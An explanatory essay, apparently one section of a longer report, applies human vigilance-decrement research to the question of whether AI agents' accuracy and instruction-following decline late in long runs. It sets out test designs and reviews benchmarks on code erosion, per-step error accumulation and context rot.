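*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* models how people produce each response. In the model, an attentive observer estimates the position of a mark and compares it with two cutoffs, one on each side of the centre of the display, while an inattentive observer guesses. Sensitivity, reluctance to report a signal, lapses of attention and guessing could all change from block to block. In the fitted model, the decline came from greater reluctance, more lapses and a change in how people guessed. So the best recent evidence suggests that late in a watch, people can usually still tell a signal from an ordinary event, but are more often inattentive or unwilling to report it.

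### Why people get worse

The most popular explanation for the decline is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues support this with experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. But some people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline. It is also hard to see how a telephone message could replenish a depleted resource. McCarley (2025), in *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement*, calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model". In a more specific version, the resource is glucose in the brain, and people also have a reserve that they draw on when the task seems worth it. This version could explain the effect of the message, but there is still little evidence for it.

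Boredom theories assume the opposite, that monitoring demands too little. As a task goes on, people report more thoughts unrelated to it, and they often do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. But boredom does not readily explain why harder tasks can produce steeper declines. One study tried to reconcile the theories by showing that performance fell when mental load was low or high but held up when it was moderate. Other researchers have not always been able to replicate this. A related theory holds that people keep the same mental resources throughout but gradually lose control over how they use them, so more go to daydreaming. Tests of that loss of control have had mixed results.

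According to the opportunity-cost theory, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the value of doing something else, and their attention drifts when the task no longer seems worth it. This fits the effect of Mackworth's telephone message, and it may explain why a study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, found no fall in sensitivity. But in one experiment rewards improved performance only briefly, and the wartime radar operators missed submarines even though the stakes were high.

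A final theory is that observers begin by overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer until their number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. In 1978 A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern. The theory explains why hits and false alarms often fall together, and why the signal rate during practice matters. It does not explain lapses on obvious signals or the effect of Mackworth's telephone message, which contained no new information about how often signals came.

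Klein and Feltmate conclude that each theory is partly true and that several causes often operate at once. Peter Hancock, a psychologist, has questioned whether the decrement is natural, arguing that it arises because someone else imposes the monitoring task. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur outside the laboratory, for example among people supervising automated cars.

### The hungry judges

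In these experiments, researchers need to control the order of events. A well-known study of Israeli parole hearings shows what can go wrong when they don't. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose days were split into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, nearly none by the end, and about 65 percent again after a break. Many readers took this as evidence that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

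But the cases did not come in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within each group. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. If 80 percent of prisoners early in a session had lawyers but only 20 percent of those at the end did, the success rate would fall from 31 to 19 percent without any change in the judges' standard.

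That difference is much smaller than the reported fall, and Danziger and his colleagues replied that the effect remained after accounting for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner also pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, about 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones, which tend to end in refusal. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a substantial part of the decline. The judges may still have become harsher as they tired, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

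An agent that leaves the most confusing files until last can create the same false impression of decline. Statistical adjustment helps only if the analyst knows what made the late files different and has recorded it. Putting the files in random order avoids the problem.

### What carries over to AI agents

These methods apply to AI agents better than the theories do, because the methods require only a series of judgements whose correct answers the experimenter knows. The table shows how they might apply to an agent that checks invoices for errors.

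| Method | With people | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | Compare equal periods of time | Compare equal numbers of invoices, or equal amounts of text in the context |
| Planted signals | Insert double jumps at known moments | Insert invoice errors at known positions |
| Sensitivity and criterion | Count hits and false alarms in each block | Count errors caught and correct invoices wrongly flagged in each block |
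| Lures | Add words that resemble the targets | Add correct invoices that look suspicious |
| Lapses | Look for misses on obvious signals | Look for misses on obvious errors, and check which invoices the agent opened |
| Order control | Keep difficulty constant or randomise it | Randomise the invoices, or move the same error between early and late positions |

Agents are in some ways easier to study than people. An experimenter can check an agent's trajectory to see whether it opened an invoice, while a psychologist has to infer a lapse from the pattern of misses. The experimenter can also give an agent the same job hundreds of times with a fresh context each time, whereas a person would soon learn where the errors were. Psychologists treat slower responses as a sign of falling alertness, but response times are less useful for agents because they depend partly on how busy the servers are.

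Planting signals also ensures that rare events occur during a test. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, gave three small language models a repetitive task in which a software tool occasionally failed. The planned failure rates ranged from one call in five to one in 10,000. No failures occurred at the three lowest rates, so Mao built another version of the test that guaranteed them. The experiment measured the length of the models' explanations of a failure and their stated confidence, but not the hits and false alarms needed to calculate d′ and c. It also did not compare early with late work.

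Mao took the idea for the experiment from research on human vigilance but did not assume that the causes were the same. This caution is sensible because most explanations for humans depend on tiredness or daydreaming, which language models do not experience. The opportunity-cost theory does not apply directly either, because an agent has nothing more enjoyable to switch to during a run. Training that penalises long runs could produce a similar result, but for a different reason.

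The theory about expectations is the most likely to have a counterpart in agents, because the effect would require only text in the context, not tiredness or boredom. After 200 invoices, an agent's context may contain 198 verdicts of "match" and two of "mismatch". That record could make the model more likely to write "match" again, which would raise c and change d′ little. This hypothesis needs testing.

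Mackworth's 10-point drop after half an hour gives no reason to expect a drop of similar size in an agent. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) note in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and involve little work, so it is an open question how far the findings apply even to office workers. The work agents do, such as writing software or analysing data, is even less like watching a pointer.

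Some papers on language models use "vigilance" in a different sense, to mean a model's ability to resist bad advice or judge whether a source is trustworthy. A model could do this well throughout a run and still miss more invoice errors toward the end.

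## Comparing early and late work within one run

A company could check whether its agent gets careless by grading the first 20 and the last 20 invoices in a run. The comparison would mean little if the agent had left the confusing invoices until last, or if a mistake on invoice 30 had caused errors in later ones. A sound test has to rule out both problems and should also show where any decline comes from.

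### A test of late work

For an agent that checks 100 invoices, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose 100 invoices of the same kind, plant errors in 20 of them, and keep a list of the right answers.
2. Shuffle the invoices afresh for every run, with the same number of planted errors in each fifth of the run.
3. Hand the invoices to the agent one at a time and require a separate verdict on each.
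4. Use the trajectory to record which invoices the agent opened, then grade its verdicts on those.
5. Before each late invoice, save a copy of the files and databases as the agent has left them. Give the copy and the invoice to a fresh agent, which has the same model, tools and instructions but none of the earlier context.

Over many shuffled runs, each invoice comes early about as often as it comes late, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Without shuffling, a change in the items can look like a change in the model. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged a series of items that began with clear cases for "yes", went on to ambiguous ones and ended with clear cases for "no". The chance of a "no" rose from 7 percent at the third item to 100 percent by the fourteenth. The models' earlier "no" answers might have made further ones more likely, but the clear "no" cases also began at the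 fourteenth item, so a model with no memory of earlier items could have given the same answers. The experiment found no significant drift when the items were mixed evenly.

Handing out the invoices one at a time stops the agent from choosing its own order. It also stops the agent from writing a script that checks all 100 at once, which would leave no early and late work to compare.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, the test needs about 430 early verdicts and 430 late ones. If each run supplies 20 of each, that takes at least 22 runs, and more if some runs go worse overall than others.

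If the fresh agent does better than the long-running agent on the same late invoices, something in the long-running agent's accumulated context is making its work worse. If the fresh agent does just as badly, either the files are in a poor state or the late items are harder. Giving a fresh agent the same items with a correct set of files can distinguish between these two explanations. The table shows how the results might look for three imaginary agents whose accuracy falls by the same amount.

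| Long-running agent, early items | Long-running agent, late items | Fresh agent, late items, same files | Fresh agent, late items, correct files | Likely source of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% | Accumulated context |
| 95% | 85% | 85% | 95% | Faults the agent left in the files |
| 95% | 85% | 85% | 85% | Harder late items |

With shuffled invoices, the last row shouldn't occur. In a software project, shuffling is often impossible because later features depend on earlier ones, so the extra comparison is the only protection.

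Comparing with a fresh agent is fair only if that agent has the information it needs. Results from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents continue after compaction, suggest that this information is easier to provide for coding than for search. All twelve models that wrote the summaries did best on coding tasks when compaction came three quarters of the way through. On search tasks, eleven of the twelve did worse at that point than when compaction came a quarter of the way through. The paper's explanation is that a search agent's progress (the candidates it has ruled out and the leads it has yet to follow) exists mainly in its context. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in files that a fresh agent can read. For a search task, the fresh agent therefore needs a complete and accurate handoff. Without one, it will fail because it lacks facts, and the long-running agent will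 look good by comparison.

The experimenter should also compare verdicts invoice by invoice, because two agents can have the same average and disagree on many items. *Judged in Company* (2026) cites a study in which between 1 and 27 percent of screening decisions changed when a model handled items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, and the overall scores did not always show these changes. Some verdicts would differ by chance even between two runs of the same fresh agent, so the experimenter has to measure that disagreement with repeated runs and subtract it.

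### Why position and context length have to vary separately

Once the verdicts are in, a regression can estimate how much each feature of a late item contributes to the errors:

logit P(correct) = b0 + b1·position + b2·log(context tokens) + b3·earlier errors + item and run effects

P(correct) is the chance that the agent gets an item right. The odds are that chance divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so 95 percent accuracy means odds of 19 to 1. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Each b is the change in the logit when that feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. If b2 is −0.3 (with natural logarithms), a context ten times as long halves the odds, so 95 percent accuracy drops to about 90 percent. The item effects account for some invoices being harder than others, wherever they appear in the run, and the run effects account for some runs going worse from start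 to finish.

In an ordinary run, this equation cannot reliably separate b1 from b2, because an invoice's position determines the context length. If the instructions take 10,000 tokens and each invoice adds 2,000, the agent always starts the tenth invoice with 28,000 tokens in its context and the hundredth with 208,000. The regression could still estimate both coefficients, because position enters as a straight line and length as a logarithm, but how it divided the effect between them would depend on that choice of curves.

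To separate them, the experimenter has to change the amount of text per invoice. In some runs the tool might return each invoice in 500 tokens, and in others it might pad the same facts with irrelevant boilerplate to 5,000. The agent would then reach invoice 40 with about 30,000 tokens in the first kind of run and 205,000 in the second. If accuracy at invoice 40 is the same in both, length is not the problem.

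In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models to process many items and combine the results, for example by judging the sentiment of each film review and reporting the overall picture. Models that did well on single items did slightly worse with roughly 20 to 100 items, and their performance collapsed at higher numbers. Context length and the number of items were both associated with the decline, but the number of items had the stronger effect. The models received all the items in a single input, not over an agent run, and a combined answer doesn't show which items the model got wrong.

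The coefficient for earlier errors, b3, is the hardest to interpret. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at invoice 15 will make mistakes before and after invoice 50, and b3 may reflect that misunderstanding rather than any effect of the earlier mistakes on the later ones. The run effects do not correct for this because the misunderstanding began partway through the run. Only experiments that deliberately insert errors can show whether earlier errors cause later ones.

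A manager who only wants to know whether late work is worse should leave context length and past mistakes out of the equation. A longer context and a record of past mistakes are two of the ways that being late in a run could make work worse. With both in the equation, b1 measures only the part of the position effect they don't explain, and it could be zero even if the agent's late work is terrible. When people keep watch for signals, their detection rate falls mostly in the first minutes, so it is also wise to plot the agent's accuracy block by block before assuming that it changes in a straight line.

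Skipped items need a separate regression, with "opened" as the outcome instead of "correct". In research tasks, an agent that finds a fact late also has fewer steps left to use it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) accounted for this by comparing findings that had the same number of remaining chances to be used. Those that arrived in a fuller context were still less likely ever to be used. Agents picked out about a third of each batch of results on arrival, whether it held 5 or 41, so the loss seemed to happen later, as the context filled up.

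### SlopCodeBench and the cost of building on one's own code

Programmers often complain that an agent's code gets messier as a project grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 software problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. It must then add support for two more programming languages, patterns that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that has written the search specifically for Python will have to rewrite much of it.

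At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation, so it starts with a fresh context. It does not see the tests and gets no instructions on how to organise the program.

The paper measures two kinds of mess. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function has a mass:

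mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. For example, a program might have ten simple functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one larger function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines. The simple functions have a combined mass of 160 and the large one has 96, so erosion is 96/256, or 0.38. If the agent then patches features into the large function until it has a complexity of 24 and 144 lines, its mass triples to 288 and erosion rises to 0.64.

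Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that rebuilds a list when a simple filter would do.

The paper tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77 percent of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5 percent. On one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never wrote a shared helper for them.

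Every model failed at least one test on every problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. That score includes tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can cause every later checkpoint to fail. Counting only the tests for new features, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints. On average across the models, the basic features worked at 64.6 percent of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5 percent at the end, while the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. If an agent crashed partway through a problem, the remaining checkpoints scored zero, which by itself lowers the late results.

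A fall in performance between checkpoints could mean that the agent's work got worse or that the work got harder. A long-running context can't explain the fall, because each checkpoint starts with a fresh agent. However, the specification adds new and often more difficult features, and the code gets larger and messier. The benchmark has no comparison in which an agent starts the last checkpoint from a clean program with the same features, so its results can't show how much of the fall comes from the agent's own earlier choices. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately kept the agent's code, because replacing it would have broken the link between early decisions and later trouble that they wanted to observe. Replacing the code in an additional comparison would have measured that link.

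The paper's results suggest that messiness isn't the main reason for the late failures. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02). The number of lines had a stronger correlation (−0.21) and was also a better predictor of cost. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, yet the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Cleaner code may still help over years of maintenance, but it did not produce more working features within eight checkpoints. The prompt mostly gave the agents a cleaner start and generally did not stop the mess from growing, though GPT-5.4's code did improve from beginning to end.

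For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects. The agents' code had twice the erosion (0.68 against 0.34) and more than twice the verbosity (0.44 against 0.19). Erosion rose over time in 53 percent of the human projects. They also calculate that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code, but this compares growth per checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, with growth per commit, a single saved change that may alter only a few lines. Many of the human projects were also mature, while the agents started from nothing.

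Newer models do only slightly better. On Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra has the best overall result, passing every test at 16.3 percent of checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best result on new features alone, at 32.1 percent. At its highest effort setting, Astra's verbosity is 0.16, below the average for the human projects, but its erosion is still 0.56. These are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether Astra's code gets worse as a project goes on.

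*Beyond Isolated Tasks* comes closer to the missing comparison. It tests agents on 963 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from six Python projects, which they work through in sequence, on top of their own earlier changes. Testing agents on isolated tasks overestimated their abilities by up to 20 percentage points, because it left out the effects of their earlier mistakes. In programming, faults left in the files are therefore a cause of late failures. They would presumably also cause problems for an agent given the same files with no memory of the work.

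### "How Fast Do Agents Rot?" and accuracy by thirds

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* provides the most direct evidence that agents' work gets worse within a run. It analysed 10,664 runs by nine models. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

Three of its four tasks give the agent a stream of simple operations. The agent has to keep several account balances up to date, follow the value of a variable among distractions, or apply a series of edits to a short string. Later operations are no more complicated than earlier ones, which is an advantage over SlopCodeBench. In the fourth task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and can't plan ahead, because inspecting a node reveals only the next one.

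Errors in these tasks carry forward, as in the running total of invoices, so scores can fall late in a run even if the agent gets no worse. The paper notes that one misapplied edit spoils everything after it. Suppose an agent has a constant 1.5 percent chance of a new error at each of 30 steps, and every error makes all later answers wrong. It would score 92 percent on the first ten steps and 68 percent on the last ten. The paper attributes the drop it found to a rising hazard rate, but it also reports that a constant hazard best fit whole-task success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Errors that carry forward would explain both results. To show a real decline, the study would have to grade each step based on the state the agent was actually in.

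The study also tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context, by giving the agents the same operations in three ways:

| Context regime | What the agent receives | Change in the odds of success when the number of steps doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −36% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −50% |
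| Padded | All the operations in a single turn | −33% |

The paper concludes that the number of steps, not context length, causes the decline. Cutting the history in the compressed regime made things worse, which is a useful warning. But it doesn't show that length is harmless, because cutting the history removes information as well as tokens. The paper suggests this when it says that the model loses the "scaffold of its own prior reasoning". A test of length would add irrelevant text while keeping every operation and result in place. None of the three regimes does this, and the padded regime, despite its name, adds no filler. The contexts were also probably tiny compared with those of an agent that has been working for hours, since they held at most 32 short operations.

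On the chain task, DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, completed every chain of two or four links, but only 67 percent of those with eight and 27 percent of those with sixteen. Every success rate in the results is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, and some of the rates are erratic. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, did better on chains of sixteen links than on chains of four.

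The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. They include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. In 21 percent of runs, the agent forgot the format of a tool call. Failures this basic are weak evidence about how agents that can work for a day will behave.

The paper's projections for real work do not follow from its stated law. Its average reliability of 0.61 per step implies a success rate of about 2 percent on eight-step tasks (0.61^8), but it projects 42 percent. A 42 percent success rate would need a reliability of about 0.90 per step, and the 24 percent projected for 100 steps would need almost 0.99. The paper may have made a separate projection for each combination of model and task and then averaged them. The few combinations that almost never fail would then keep the average high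 at long lengths, much as reliable runs do in METR's data. Even if that explains the mismatch, these figures are not a sound basis for planning a deployment.

### Where agents break, and which skill fails

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that agents have no universal breaking point, because it varies widely between kinds of work. They built a benchmark called HORIZON and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from versions of GPT-5 and Claude in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A robot agent might reliably move a single block but fail completely when the job needs three steps in a row, while web agents can handle a similar number of steps.

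One way to define a task's length is the smallest number of useful actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has a length of eight, even if a clumsy agent takes 50 actions. With this definition, an agent's wasted actions don't make a short task look long.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task, such as an extra permission check or another filter in a database query. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one job. Because an inserted step can make the whole task more intricate, depth extension can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. With breadth extension, an experimenter could easily do this by shuffling the joined tasks, scoring each one on its own, and checking whether the same task goes worse when it comes last. HORIZON instead uses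 both methods to compare whole jobs of different lengths.

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues had a language model read the failed trajectories and assign each to one or more of seven categories. These cover problems with the agent's surroundings, its reading of the instructions, false assumptions, planning, the build-up of past errors, memory limits, and forgetting a constraint. On a trial set of 40 trajectories, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate.

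That finding is plausible, but it doesn't show that memory or planning gets worse during a run. An agent has little to forget in a three-step task. If an agent had the same small chance of losing a constraint at every step, forgetting would still account for more failures in longer tasks.

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) gave agents perfect help with one skill at a time to see which skill was holding them back. They used three simple games in which a program can calculate the best move at any point. In ListWorld, the agent removes unwanted elements from a list, working from left to right. In TreeWorld, it searches the branches of a tree for a particular value, and in GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The help took three forms: a hint about the next step of a good plan, an accurate statement of the current situation, and "history pruning", which replaces the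 whole history with that statement.

Planning hints helped fairly consistently across model sizes. The effects of the other aids depended on the game. Pruning helped most in ListWorld, where each removal changes the numbering of the remaining elements. Stating the current situation helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored.

Pruning helped the smaller versions of Qwen3, an open model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the larger ones, with 14 and 32 billion, did worse on average without their history. This pruning experiment is a better test of the context than the compressed regime in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, because the accurate statement contained everything needed to choose the best move. The larger models must have been getting something else from their history, perhaps a worked example of how to reason about the game. Where pruning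 helped, the reason is unclear, because pruning both shortens the context and removes the agent's earlier mistakes.

Rakhsha and colleagues counted a step as accurate if it was one of the best moves from the agent's actual position. In some settings more than 60 percent of steps were accurate, even though the agents almost never finished the task. This can happen without accuracy falling late in the run. In ListWorld a single wrong removal makes the task fail, so an agent that is accurate 60 percent of the time would complete ten removals in only 0.6 percent of attempts. The paper reports step accuracy for tasks of different lengths. The same data could show how accuracy changes from the beginning of a run to the end, although the moves would not all be equally hard.

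### Evidence from a working programming agent

The study closest to the regression above is *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). It was designed to test whether agents follow a rule less often when it sits in a long or badly organised file of instructions. The rule required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment, so a program could check each function automatically. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence showed that the agent was following the instruction.

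McMillan found that the agent became less likely to follow the rule as it wrote more functions. The length of the file and the presence of a contradictory instruction made no difference, and the rule's position in the file had no detectable effect. In the main set of runs, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6 percent, after allowing for differences between runs and tasks. At that rate, an agent that followed the rule 75 percent of the time on its first function would follow it about 57 percent of the time on its fifteenth. The odds also fell in smaller sets of runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and with a larger program.

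The slope behind this average varied widely by task. It was flat overall when the agent added a login system, gentle when it reorganised a sidebar, and steep when it built a dashboard, where the odds fell by 17 percent per function. The decline was also uneven. Among runs with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, which is too early to attribute to the length of the work, and agents often returned to the rule afterwards.

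The agent also chose the order in which it wrote the functions, so the late ones may have differed in kind from the early ones. McMillan partly addressed this by looking at each type of file separately. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of the interface) fell from 98 percent in the first three functions to 14 percent from the sixteenth on, but it stayed high throughout in files that defined pages and layouts. The decline in component files is hard to attribute to a changing mix of file types, though functions within a type may still have differed. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the results and says it needs replication. The equation also left out context length and earlier omissions, so it can't show why compliance fell.

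Forgetting a comment is a minor fault, and after McMillan controlled for differences between tasks, compliance had no detectable relationship with how many of the task's tests the code passed. The result is evidence that agents stop following a standing instruction as they work, but it doesn't show whether the code itself gets worse.

Some studies, including the balanced series in *AMEL*, have found no effect of position. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also tested this by giving models between 2 and 12 requirements in a single prompt, in random order. Position explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in whether a model met a requirement. But both tests are short, and neither follows an agent through hours of work, so they can't rule out a decline that develops only with a long context or a long record of mistakes.

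None of these studies meets the full design. The table shows what each one has.

| Study | Late work as hard as early work | Later steps not penalised for earlier errors | Fresh agent tried on the same late items | Context length varied separately from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No |
| *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* | Roughly | No | No | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
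| Rakhsha and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| McMillan | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| *AMEL* | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The most serious gap is the lack of a fresh agent for comparison, without which a fall in late scores can't be attributed to the agent's context. McMillan's experiment could add one with modest changes. The harness could request a fixed set of similar functions in random order, copy the project before each late function, and have a fresh agent write that function from the copy. Making the tool results longer in half the runs would separate the effect of context length from that of a function's position in the run. McMillan has already run 1,650 sessions, which would be more than enough for a first answer, but the experiment would need to measure a fault that matters instead of one comment per function.

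## What a growing context does to performance

The three-regime comparison in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* could not show whether a longer context by itself makes an agent's work worse. Researchers have come closer to answering this by using simpler tasks.

### How attention shares out its weight

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token draws information from the tokens before it through a calculation called attention. The current token has a query and each earlier token has a key, both of them lists of d numbers. As Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, set out, the model multiplies the query by each key, adds up the products and divides by √d. This gives each earlier token a score s, which the model turns into a weight:

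weight of token j = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)]

Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose the only relevant token scores 8, tokens that closely resemble it score 7, and all other tokens score 0.

| Rest of the context | Weight on the token that matters |
|---|---|
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens | 75% |
| 10,000 irrelevant tokens | 23% |
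| 100,000 irrelevant tokens | 3% |
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 4 similar ones | 36% |

Each similar token takes as much weight as about 1,100 irrelevant ones, so a few similar tokens can do more harm than pages of irrelevant text. A model can compensate by scoring the right token higher. If the text becomes ten times as long, the gap between that token's score and the others has to grow by only 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to keep its weight the same. Models also run many attention calculations in parallel, and training can make these concentrate their weight on fewer tokens, so a longer context doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

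Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to what a model uses. In the small models that Dangal and Shakya measured, a token 50 positions back received 79 to 90 percent less attention than one 5 positions back. But the models whose attention fell fastest were not consistently the worst at retrieving facts. Increasing attention to punctuation and words such as "of", which may help carry information forward, did not reliably improve the models' predictions. However, the researchers did not increase attention to the facts themselves, and they tested distances under 100 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about dilution over 100,000 tokens.

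During a long run, an agent's context can change in several ways at once. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start to flag every unsigned invoice above 5,000 dollars. By invoice 90, the context also contains 89 other invoices, so it is longer and the rule is much further from the end. Some of those invoices may quote suppliers' own signature rules, which could distract the model because they resemble the user's rule. If the user raised the limit to 8,000 dollars at invoice 40, the context contains both the old instruction and the new one. An experimenter can test these effects separately by adding filler, moving the rule, adding similar rules, or changing the rule partway through.

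### Chroma's "Context Rot" experiments

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma works on retrieval, which gives a model selected passages instead of everything available, so it benefits if long contexts prove unreliable. But it published its code, and its main experiment kept the question's difficulty constant.

In that experiment, a model had to answer a question using one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long text. Chroma kept the needle and question the same and added irrelevant text, testing eight lengths and eleven needle positions. Models did well on short inputs but worse as the text grew. Accuracy fell faster when the needle had less in common with the question. This matters for agents because instructions often use different words from the material they apply to. For example, a rule about unsigned invoices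 may apply to a page with an empty box at the bottom.

Chroma then added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. The four distractors contained a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the narrator no longer considered the best. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. In one set of texts, the classmate's worst advice and the high-school advice appeared most often in wrong answers. The outdated advice appeared less often, perhaps because it was marked as outdated. Old instructions and file contents in an agent's context often aren't marked that way.

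Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models gave the most confident wrong answers. In an agent's work, a missing answer would leave a gap that the user can see, but a wrong answer would put a false entry in the results.

The arrangement of the surrounding text affects performance too, along with its length and any distractors. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order than when it left the essays intact. Chroma does not know why shuffling helped.

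The needle's position made no notable difference. But when models had to copy a long series of one repeated word with a single different word in it, they placed that word correctly more often when it came near the beginning. Earlier research summarised by Dangal and Shakya found that models retrieved facts less accurately from the middle of a long text. So the effect of position seems to depend on the task and the model.

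Chroma also asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered each question twice, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did much better with the short version, even when they could reason before answering. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history didn't contain two dates that were in it. Some of the extra text looked relevant, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction, but an agent's context also combines the two.

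### Results for newer models

MRCR, a harder needle test, uses a long conversation containing several very similar requests, such as for poems on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the response to the one specified. The table gives results for the version with eight similar requests, from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the company blog CodingFleet, and Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

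| Model | Score near 1 million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Willison |

The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra cover inputs from 512,000 to 1 million tokens, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences show that a context window's size is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9 percent at around 128,000 tokens and 26.3 percent at 1 million. Newer versions are not always better. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6.

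GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens is the strongest evidence that context rot is not inevitable. Willison writes that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the long-standing problems with long contexts. An agent that mostly looks up facts could therefore use several hundred thousand tokens without getting worse.

Anthropic's models still do worse on longer inputs in GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces connections through a large network. According to Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at 1 million, while Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But Chroma points out that a longer input in this test means a bigger network, so the task gets harder as well as longer.

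Anthropic also says that its Fable 5 model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. The model's window holds 1 million tokens, so it can't have held all that text at once, and the claim must cover the model together with its notes and whatever the harness does when the window fills. Alongside GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context, so even a model that reads long texts almost perfectly needs help with runs that are too long for its window.

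### The Fatigue Index

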